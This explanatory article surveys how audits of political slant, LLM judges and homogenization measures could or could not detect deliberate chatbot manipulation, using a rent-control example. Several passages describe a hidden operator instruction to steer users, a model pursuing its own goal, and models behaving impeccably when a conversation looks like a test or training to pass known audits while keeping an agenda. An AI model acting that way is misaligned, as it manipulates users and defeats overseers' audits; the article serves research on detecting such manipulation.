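# Can detectors of unintended opinion steering also catch deliberate AI manipulation?

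## What separates unintended steering from deliberate manipulation

People ask chatbots built on large language models about politics, money, health and much else, and the answers can change what they believe. That influence can be an unintended by-product of how a developer built the model, or it can be the purpose of the answer. Researchers have developed ways to measure three forms of unintended influence: political slant (a consistent tilt of a model's answers towards one side of a contested question), default framings, and the growing sameness of what people write and think with a model's help. Safety researchers test whether models manipulate people on purpose. Whether a tool built to measure slant can also catch manipulation depends on how the two differ and how much of that difference anyone can observe.

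### One answer, three possible causes

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her city should bring in rent control. The answer spends four sentences on the argument that price caps shrink the housing supply and half a sentence on the tenants who could stay in their homes. Every statement is defensible. There are at least three possible reasons for the imbalance.

The model's slant against rent control may have come from its training, without anyone having decided on it. Critics of rent control may have written more of the text it learned from, or the people the developer hired to rate draft answers may have preferred answers that opposed rent control.

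The operator, the organisation that runs the chatbot, may have ordered the steering. Operators direct a model through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. A landlords' association that runs a chatbot could add a line telling the model to present rent control unfavourably and to hide the instruction from users. The association would then be the principal, meaning the person, company or state whose interests the steering serves.

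Or the model may pursue a goal of its own. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how that could happen without any designer intending it. Developers commonly train models to produce answers that human raters approve of, which gives the models an incentive to win approval by whatever means work. For example, a model that had learned to keep users talking might pick the one-sided answer because it serves that goal.

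The tenant reads the same few lines in all three cases. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) observe in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that steering can enter through training or through an instruction, and that users may take the result for personalised or helpful advice either way. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) note in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that influence that once came from visible interface tricks now comes through default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation, so help and manipulation look alike.

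To identify what caused a tilt in a model's answers, an investigator has to go beyond the text and examine the system prompt, the training records or the model's internal workings, or test how the answers change under different conditions. Removing the system prompt should eliminate a tilt that came from the prompt but not one that came from training data. A goal the model itself holds is harder to isolate because it also comes from training.

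### Steering, persuasion, nudging, deception

Steering is any change in users' beliefs that a model causes. It is unintended if neither the model nor its makers aimed at the change. If the tenant reads the lopsided answer and their beliefs don't change, the answer is slanted but has not steered them.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly as influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits their biases and mental shortcuts. The definition excludes coercion because it leaves the person no acceptable alternative.

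Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or changing their costs. The standard example is the default on an organ donation form, which greatly affects how many people register because most never change it. A chatbot nudges when it lists one option first or offers to draft a letter for one side only. Some nudges are harmless, but others are close enough to manipulation that European lawmakers discuss the two together. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which reproduces part of the preamble to the EU's AI law, refers to nudging people into decisions in ways that impair their autonomy.

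Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Both Carroll and El-Sayed treat it as a special case of manipulation. A person can deceive with true statements, for example by keeping a traveller off a flight with accounts of recent plane crashes that really happened. Manipulation can also work without deception, since a guilt trip can sway someone who believes nothing untrue. A fact-checker could therefore find every line of the rent-control answer true without learning whether the answer is manipulative.

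### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what manipulation is, and what a detector (any method whose result is used to claim that a model steers opinion) would have to find depends on which definition is used.

Carroll and colleagues describe four properties on which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on a definition themselves. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. They discuss *harm* by asking whether she would have been better off had the system not acted. Because the intent here is the system's, an answer can be deliberate on the model's part even if its makers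 did not intend it.

Having an incentive to manipulate is different from intending to. A model may never act on an incentive because it had too little training or capacity, and a model could in principle manipulate by chance. Intent distinguishes a system that reliably acts on its incentives, but it is very hard to establish. Henry Ashton, one of the paper's four authors, has proposed that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and stood to benefit. To check the last two conditions, a researcher needs to know what the system expects and what its goals are, and neither can be read directly from a language model.

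Researchers can also change the situation so that the system's old behaviour no longer sways the user, then see whether it switches to another behaviour that preserves its influence. If a tenant is unmoved by the chatbot's housing-supply argument and the chatbot starts talking about neighbourhood crime instead, planning becomes a better explanation than an accident of the data.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define an output as manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way that is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must also be likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. The definition doesn't mention purpose. Whether an answer that plays on the tenant's fear of losing her home meets it doesn't depend on who or what introduced the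 appeal to fear, which suits a detector that has only the text. But real persuasion mixes legitimate and manipulative appeals, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise while shaming the client about her body.

The philosopher Robert Noggle also ties manipulation to damaged thinking, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses his phrase "faulty mental state" for what manipulation produces. But Noggle's account requires intention. As *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) reports it, the manipulator intends to trick the target into violating a norm of belief, desire or emotion; in a later version, the manipulator intends to induce a mistake. A scammer who poses as a relative in trouble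 fits this account, but a skewed dataset doesn't, however badly it misleads, because it has no intentions. The same rent-control answer can therefore count as manipulation under one of El-Sayed's and Noggle's definitions but not the other, depending on whether anyone intended to mislead, which the text doesn't show.

Another popular view is that manipulation must be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that plenty of manipulation is open. A father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York is manipulating her, even if she knows it. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would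 stop being manipulation once the victim saw through it, and responsibility would begin to shift from the manipulator to the victim.

Klenk proposes that carelessness is enough for manipulation. On his original definition, a person acts manipulatively if she aims to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregards whether her method shows them any reasons for it. He later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because many manipulators plan with great care but are indifferent to whether the target comes to see reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk considers a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. She also counts as a manipulator, though even close scrutiny of her speeches would not reveal it.

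His account also covers machines, because it allows a function to take the place of an intention. On his account, a video recommender manipulates people if its function is to hold attention and it would show an extremist clip as readily as a lecture if the clip held attention better. This is true even if no engineer intended it. The same goes for a company that lets software test versions of a web page and automatically keep whichever sells most. If that version contains a trick, the company has manipulated its customers without knowing it.

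On Klenk's account, a good deal of the unintended steering that slant researchers study may count as manipulation. He excludes purely accidental influence, so a slant that the model picked up from its training text, and that serves no function, is not manipulation. But if the slant is there because raters rewarded confident, one-sided answers and training then optimised for their approval, its function is to please, not to show the tenant her reasons. She may then have been manipulated, even though nobody intended to change her opinion on rent control.

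Klenk sketches a test that compares what the system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this user, and treats a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. This is closer to a usable detector than anything in the other accounts, but someone has to supply the ideal answer, and people will disagree about what that is for rent control. Klenk acknowledges a worse problem, which is that generative AI might count as manipulative by its very nature, and the label would then no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Some philosophers would accept a broad definition. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards on deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other.

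A narrow definition of deliberate manipulation is more useful for comparing detectors because it gives them a clear case to succeed or fail on. Here, the term means influence that bypasses the user's reasoning to serve a goal the user isn't told about. The landlords' secret instruction qualifies if the resulting answer plays on the tenant's fears or hides information she would need. The open guilt trip does not qualify, though Klenk would count it. Whether slant that arose from training for approval qualifies is disputed, so a detector's result on such slant reflects the chosen definition as much as the model.

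### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The prohibition applies where this happens "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of individuals or groups, as quoted in *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

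Lawmakers deliberately extended the EU's ban on manipulative AI to cover effects as well as intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's first proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and the final text added cases where the change is an effect of the system, even if unintended. However, the word "purposefully" suggests that intent still matters. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which examines a 2023 draft, interprets the word as requiring an inquiry into incentive, intent and covertness, with intent used to distinguish systems that manipulate only incidentally. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give more weight to effect. They define purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances, and they apply the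 ban even if the provider intended no harm. They make an exception if the result is incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent and limit it.

A detector that cannot identify intent is therefore of some legal use. Evidence that a system distorts behaviour is directly relevant to one of the conditions, but it does not establish the others. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant financial, physical or psychological harm, and there must be a plausible causal chain from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

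Most opinion steering will fall short of that. The Future of Privacy Forum says automated profiling for political targeting could affect citizens significantly without doing them significant harm, and the case of the tenant who changes her mind about rent control seems similar. Whether the exception for incidental results applies also depends on what the company knew and did, which investigators will find in its files, not in its chatbot's answers. Nobody has yet tested any of this in practice. Authorities could enforce the ban from August 2025, but about a year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum said in another post in the same series that it knew of no enforcement action.

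Courts have long had to judge purposes they cannot observe. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists ways to attribute a purpose to an AI system, based on the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or effects that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence law. If foreseeability is the standard, an audit that found steering last year is evidence about the company's intent this year, because the company can no longer say it did not know.

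### How researchers test for steering

To show that a model changes beliefs, researchers run a randomised experiment. They randomly assign people to groups that get different treatments, such as a conversation with the chatbot or none, and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. Random assignment means the groups should differ, on average, only in their treatment. What the result means depends on what the control group, which serves as the baseline, receives. In their study of advice-giving chatbots, Smith and colleagues had 488 people talk to a model with a harmful hidden objective, some with on-screen warnings about its tactics and some without. Beliefs shifted towards the model's objective 78% less among those who saw the warnings. Because the control group also talked to the manipulative chatbot, that figure measures how well the warnings work. Measuring how far the chatbot itself moves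 people would require a control group that had no chatbot.

An experiment of this kind detects a change in belief regardless of its cause. It can provide evidence about intent only when the researchers supplied the intent themselves, usually through a system prompt.

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so much of the testing examines the model's answers instead. There are far too many answers for humans to read, so researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model told to score or classify another model's answers against written criteria. It is unclear how far these scores can be trusted. *ASSERT*, a Microsoft study (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), used LLM judges to check 120 conversations between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a simulated user for deception. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rated 80% of the conversations free of deception, while xAI's Grok 4.3 rated 95% of the same conversations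 free of it. Generating new conversations under the same settings moved the figure only between 82% and 87%, so chance does not explain the gap.

Similar totals can also be misleading, because two judges may flag different conversations. When GPT-5.5 judged its own conversations, its total was within two points of Opus 4.7's. At least one of them flagged 36 of the 120 conversations, but both flagged only ten.

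A longer checklist can also produce more false positives. In the scheme that Fogliato and colleagues use, a conversation fails if it fails any applicable criterion. If a judge wrongly flags each criterion with probability α, independently, then a clean conversation with *k* criteria fails with probability 1 − (1 − α)<sup>k</sup>, or about 18% for ten criteria and a 2% error rate. A researcher who splits a definition of manipulation into finer parts can thus make a model look more manipulative even though the model hasn't changed.

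Fogliato and colleagues considered restricting deception to strategic falsehoods but decided against it because a transcript alone does not identify intent. Their judges instead look for claims that conflict with, or go beyond, a supplied set of reference facts. A judge following this rule can identify the rent-control answer as misleading but has no basis for determining on whose behalf it misleads.

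### Three questions for every method

A method that researchers built for unintended steering transfers if it also works on deliberate manipulation. Three questions bring out whether it does.

An audit designed to measure left-right bias will detect deliberate steering like the landlords' instruction, because rent control divides people along that line. It may well miss an instruction to favour one insurer or to make voters feel that voting is pointless.

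A detector can be useful even if it cannot separate deliberate from unintended steering, and European law gives weight to effects regardless of intent. But a detector that cannot distinguish the causes of steering does not show which remedy is needed. Skewed data calls for retraining, a secret instruction calls for action against the operator who wrote it, and a model that pursues its own ends may have to be withdrawn.

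A detector of unintended slant may miss deliberate manipulation because the principal behind it has a reason to hide it from auditors. The principal can restrict the steering to tenants in one city in the week before a vote, or have the model behave impeccably whenever a conversation looks like a test. Fogliato and colleagues point out that situations missing from an audit cannot affect its result, and that collecting more conversations of the same kind only gives a more precise answer about that kind. An audit that asked the landlords' chatbot ten thousand questions about housing policy would find no steering if none of them came from a tenant in the targeted city.

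## Audits of political slant and framing in model answers

The most common way to look for slant is to send a model many political requests and score its answers. These audits involve no users, so they can detect slant but cannot show whether the answers steer anyone's opinions.

### How an audit works

Auditors first choose topics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) took 100 topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural disputes such as those over gender roles and parenting. For *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues drew topics from users' own messages. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of chatbot conversations, filtered them down to 32,100 political ones, grouped similar messages with software, and drew 212 issues from the groups by hand.

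Next the auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature under test. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of rent control, and the other for one against it. If one essay is better, the model may favour that side, but that side may also have stronger evidence, or the difference may be chance. Models generate text partly at random, so auditors collect several answers to each prompt, and Röttger and colleagues collected five.

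An LLM judge then scores the answers against written criteria. To choose the judge, Röttger and colleagues compared 13 models on 500 answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The best model almost never labelled an answer in favour of something as being against it. Most of its errors were about whether an answer was wholly or mostly one-sided.

Finally, the auditor averages the scores, either over all prompts or separately for each topic. An average over all prompts describes the model's general behavior but can hide a single topic on which the model behaves very differently.

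In early audits, researchers gave models ready-made questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which places people on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian axes based on how strongly they agree with a list of statements. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that the results mislead because a model forced to pick an option often takes a different position from the one it takes when it can answer freely, and rewording a statement can change its pick. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a later test of the same questionnaire, found that a model's coordinates vary too much for a single run to be reliable.

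### Three measures of slant

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-prompt audit, which measures whether a model treats two opposing requests equally well. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and the requests include essays, stories, jokes and reviews of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defended one side in three detailed paragraphs and gave the other a few bullet points would score low.

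Even-handedness scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The companies have since released newer models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

In 92% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about whether a pair was even-handed, and it agreed with Opus 4.1 in 94%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Because most pairs pass, high agreement is partly expected by chance. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would still agree on 82% of them.

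The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a pattern in the judges' disagreements. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was clearly more persuasive, while Claude failed them. Someone trying to steer readers unnoticed would aim for that kind of imbalance.

OpenAI's test measures whether a single answer is neutral. Its roughly 500 prompts cover each topic in five political tones, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One charged conservative prompt, for example, describes immigration as an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border. The judge, a version of GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five axes of bias:

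- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts had more effect than charged conservative ones.

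OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so the estimate depends on the threshold OpenAI chose for counting an answer as biased, which its post does not give.

OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of all answers, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that during one week about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day the shares were about 10% and more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If ChatGPT's shares were similar to those of the ordinary week, 0.01% of all answers would equal about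 one political answer in 575, or about 2% of election answers if all the biased answers concerned elections. The comparison is rough because it combines two companies and two years, but it shows that a campaign could steer one election answer in fifty without exceeding OpenAI's figure.

A third design has readers score the slant. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientists Hall, Westwood and Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, without the models' names, which produced 180,126 judgments of slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views, with Google's the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The researchers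 also found that language models were poor at predicting which answers people would see as biased, so an LLM judge is no substitute for these readers.

### Default framings in writing help

A user who asks for a blog post about rent control may not say which side it should take. *IssueBench* measures which position a model takes in that situation. Röttger and colleagues turned real requests for writing help into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank, and kept the users' spelling mistakes. They combined the templates with 212 issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to get 2.49 million prompts, and used a sample of 636,000 in their experiments.

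A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral wording took the same position. All eight models tested in late 2024 had a default stance on at least 70% of issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the stance was for or against rather than neutral. For instance, it wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

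Röttger and colleagues could compare the models' positions with US voters' views on 20 issues. On 17, every model was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters, but the researchers could not determine why. A model might support same-sex marriage because Democrats do, or because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness.

Defaults also affect users who state a position. The more favourably GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to get wholly negative text about it. When the researchers asked for a negative text, the model consistently added points in favour on 86 of the 212 issues.

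The models' similarity may be the most useful result for detecting deliberate steering, because it makes a model that departs sharply from the others on one subject stand out. Röttger and colleagues compared the models' spread of stances on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and even the two least similar models differed by only 0.02 on average. The two clearest departures both concerned Chinese politics. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was often neutral about internet restrictions in China, where the others leaned negative, and mostly wrote positively about China's political system. An audit would find the same slant whether a state had ordered it or Qwen had learned from different texts.

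### Why newer results conflict

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on its own even-handedness test, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed two of the models on 34 to 36 of them. A test this small proves little, since a model that fails 8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 36.

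Models do much worse on other measures. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew up 50 pairs of political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each subject. Their sentiment consistency score measures whether the two answers use similar rhetoric. The judge looked for 38 techniques, including selective caveats, loaded words and stricter demands for proof from one side. Their helpfulness consistency score measures how fully the model engages with each request. They also ran Anthropic's public test on the same models.

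| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 helps both sides about equally in nine cases out of ten, but its wording often favours one of them. GPT-5.5 graded its own answers in this test. Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can do well on either one and still answer badly. A model that hedges everything has balanced rhetoric but helps nobody, while one that adopts whatever framing the prompt invites helps everyone but is manipulative in both directions.

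A model can also treat two opposing requests equally and still give a slanted answer to a neutral question. Asked for one essay supporting rent control and one opposing it, a chatbot might write two equally good essays and pass Anthropic's paired-prompt test. But a tenant who asks it whether her city should bring in rent control might get four sentences against and half a sentence for. OpenAI's axis for one-sided coverage is meant to catch this kind of slant, which a paired-prompt audit isn't designed to detect.

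Perceived slant depends on the reader. People can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, or miss an omission if they don't know what was left out. An answer that readers rate as neutral could therefore still serve a covert manipulator's purpose.

Similar tests can give conflicting results. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a *Washington Post* test based on questions from the Hall, Westwood and Grimmer study. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini gave both sides in over 90% of its answers. The ChatGPT result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's very low estimate of bias in real traffic, although the *Post* tested a later model and asked only about policy disputes.

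The political midpoint also varies by country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an audit of 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues. Five of the six models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

Tests that force a model to choose produce the most dramatic numbers. Researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The method also has the same weakness as the old questionnaires, because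 a model that must choose may express a preference it would not show in an ordinary answer.

### From political sides to companies and states

A political audit should detect slant in a model ordered to favour one party on every issue, but it can't show whether the slant came from such an order or from training. Phan and colleagues report that leading models' answers to charged questions are often indistinguishable from those of a model told to appear neutral while covertly pushing partisan views.

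Many principals, however, have no interest in left-right politics. To test whether a model favours one of these principals, an auditor can keep the paired design and swap the names of two companies. Suppose she suspects that a chatbot promotes insurer A. Her first prompt describes a customer whose water-damage claim A has refused and who is thinking of moving to insurer B. Her second prompt is identical except that B refused the claim and A is the alternative.

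A judge rates how well each answer treats the insurer that refused the claim, from −3 to +3. When A refused, the chatbot remarks that such refusals are common and suggests rereading the policy, which the judge rates −1. When B refused, it recommends a formal complaint and a new insurer, which gets −3. Each rating combines the effect of the facts, *q*, with the chatbot's favour towards A over B, *f*:

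*r*<sub>A</sub> = *q* + *f* = −1

*r*<sub>B</sub> = *q* − *f* = −3

Half the difference between the ratings is *f* = (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/2 = 1. The facts cancel out because they are the same in both versions. The auditor repeats this with other situations, such as a price rise or a late payment, and averages *f*.

She then needs to know how large *f* would be in a chatbot with no agenda. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) needed a similar baseline in *Poli-Bias*, which tested whether models treat states unequally. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law against another, swapped the aggressor and the victim, and had seven models classify, rate or defend the act. A judge scored how unequal the two answers were, from 0 to 15. As controls, they used fictional countries and real pairs without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany, and also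 reworded the opening sentence without swapping the countries.

Rewording alone produced substantial differences, so an auditor who ignored this baseline would mistake ordinary inconsistency for favouritism. Swapping countries in conflict or political tension added 1.24 points to the baseline, and swapping the control countries added 0.57.

All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The two Qwen models scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs involving China than their average for other such pairs, while the remaining models scored at most 0.55 points higher. Part of Qwen's unevenness came from rejecting a scenario as implausible when one country was the aggressor but not when the other was, which the smaller Qwen model did in 22.3% of pairs. Such a rejection can just as easily come from a safety rule or the model's knowledge of the countries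 as from an instruction to protect one of them.

The language of a prompt can also make a model appear loyal to a state. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. An auditor who tests one state's case in Arabic and its rival's in Persian would measure this tendency along with any loyalty to either state.

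A chatbot may also favour company A because A really does treat its customers better. To check, the auditor can run the same pairs on other developers' models. If they all favour A, its reputation is the likelier explanation. If only this chatbot does, she can rerun the pairs without the operator's system prompt, if she has access to the underlying model. If the model still favours A, she has to find out whether the developer made it do so deliberately.

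The auditor also has to suspect the right company, because comparing insurers won't expose a chatbot that works for a pharmacy chain. Even among twenty insurers, testing all 190 pairs takes 76,000 answers, with 40 situations, two versions of each and five answers to each prompt. Comparing each insurer with one fictional company reduces that to 8,000, and any general distrust of an unknown name affects all twenty comparisons equally.

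### Agendas that an audit misses

OpenAI's 100 topics come largely from party platforms, so a chatbot that pushed an agenda on one city's zoning rules would probably score the same as one that didn't. Even bias on a listed topic can barely change the average. Anthropic's test has nine pairs per topic and weights all 1,350 pairs equally, so a chatbot that failed every pair on housing and passed all the others would lose only about 0.7 percentage points (9/1,350).

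Publishing a result for each topic would help, but it adds false positives, as a longer checklist does. At a false-positive rate of 5% per topic, an audit of 150 topics would flag seven or eight, on average, in a clean model.

Standard audits also cannot detect steering aimed at particular users, because they send prompts without a user's history. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers lean slightly towards a user's party when its memory of earlier conversations is on. Auditors can add a user profile to the prompt, as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) did to test how models adapt to users. But covering every combination of the 50 US states and ten age groups would increase Anthropic's test from 1,350 pairs of prompts to 675,000.

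A developer's own audit can also miss slant that its customers add. Anthropic says businesses that build on Claude through its developer interface need not follow its standards of even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. The landlords' association could therefore build its slanted chatbot on a model that scores 99% on the audit.

A paired-prompt audit misses manipulation that treats both parties alike. If a model tells Democrats and Republicans, with equal sympathy and detail, that their vote won't make any difference, the pair passes because the audit measures only differences between the two answers. The audit also misses a model that frightens everyone into continuing the conversation. A test that scores single answers is more likely to catch these tactics, but only if its criteria include them. OpenAI's five axes cover political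 opinions and one-sided coverage, but not guilt, fear or discouraging people from voting.

### What a broad audit still achieves

Crude steering is still the easiest kind to carry out, and a broad audit makes it riskier. If a company tilted every political answer towards one party, several of these tests would probably detect it. Grok's result in the Swedish study shows that audits can detect a slant that someone may have wanted, though the evidence about intent came from Elon Musk rather than from the texts. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, pointed out in Chalmers University of Technology's account that Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own politics.

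To avoid detection, a principal has to limit the steering to fewer subjects or people, which takes more planning and usually reaches a smaller audience. The smaller audience matters less in a close local election, where a few hundred readers may be enough to change the result.

Training a model to pass a known test also takes little data. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 training prompts to raise a small Qwen model's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%, higher than any leading model they tried. They wanted to make the model fairer, and its rhetoric became more balanced, but a principal could train a model in the same way and keep an agenda on other subjects. A model could also recognise the published prompts and behave well when it sees them. Auditors can make both tactics harder by keeping some of their topics and prompts secret and replacing them regularly.

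## Measures of sameness in writing and opinion

A slant audit measures which way a model's answers lean. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of texts or opinions across people who use the same or similar models, and research on it measures how much answers or people differ from one another. A measure of variety can miss a campaign against rent control, for example, because the campaign could move public opinion a long way without making people any more alike.

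### Spread and direction

The simplest case is a survey. Suppose four tenants rate rent control from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average:

σ = √[ Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − mean)² / *n* ]

The table shows what different kinds of influence do to four opinions that start at 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Change | Opinions afterwards | Mean | Standard deviation |
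|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Everyone moves to 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Everyone rises by 1 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 2.24 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 | 6 | 1.12 |
| Each side moves 1 point outwards | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 5 | 3.16 |

If everyone's opinion moves to the group's mean, the spread disappears and the mean stays the same. A one-directional campaign that raises every opinion by a point changes the mean but not the spread, so a researcher who tracked only the spread would miss it. A campaign that draws people towards its own position changes both. One that sets people against each other increases the spread, which looks like the opposite of homogenization. But a wider spread doesn't prove there was such a campaign, since ordinary chatbot conversations slightly widened the spread of opinions in one experiment.

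Measures of variety in text also can't detect a shift from one position to another if the texts stay equally varied, because they compare texts with each other and not with a fixed position. A hundred essays for rent control would score the same as a hundred equally varied essays against it.

Sameness among models is different from sameness among their users. Models can give near-identical answers without making users more alike, if users ignore or rework those answers. People who all use one model can also become more alike, even if that model differs from all the others.

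### How alike the models are

Many studies use embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings **u** and **v** is their cosine similarity:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

For the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.8. Identical directions score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

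*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to one request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two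 to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline.

Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

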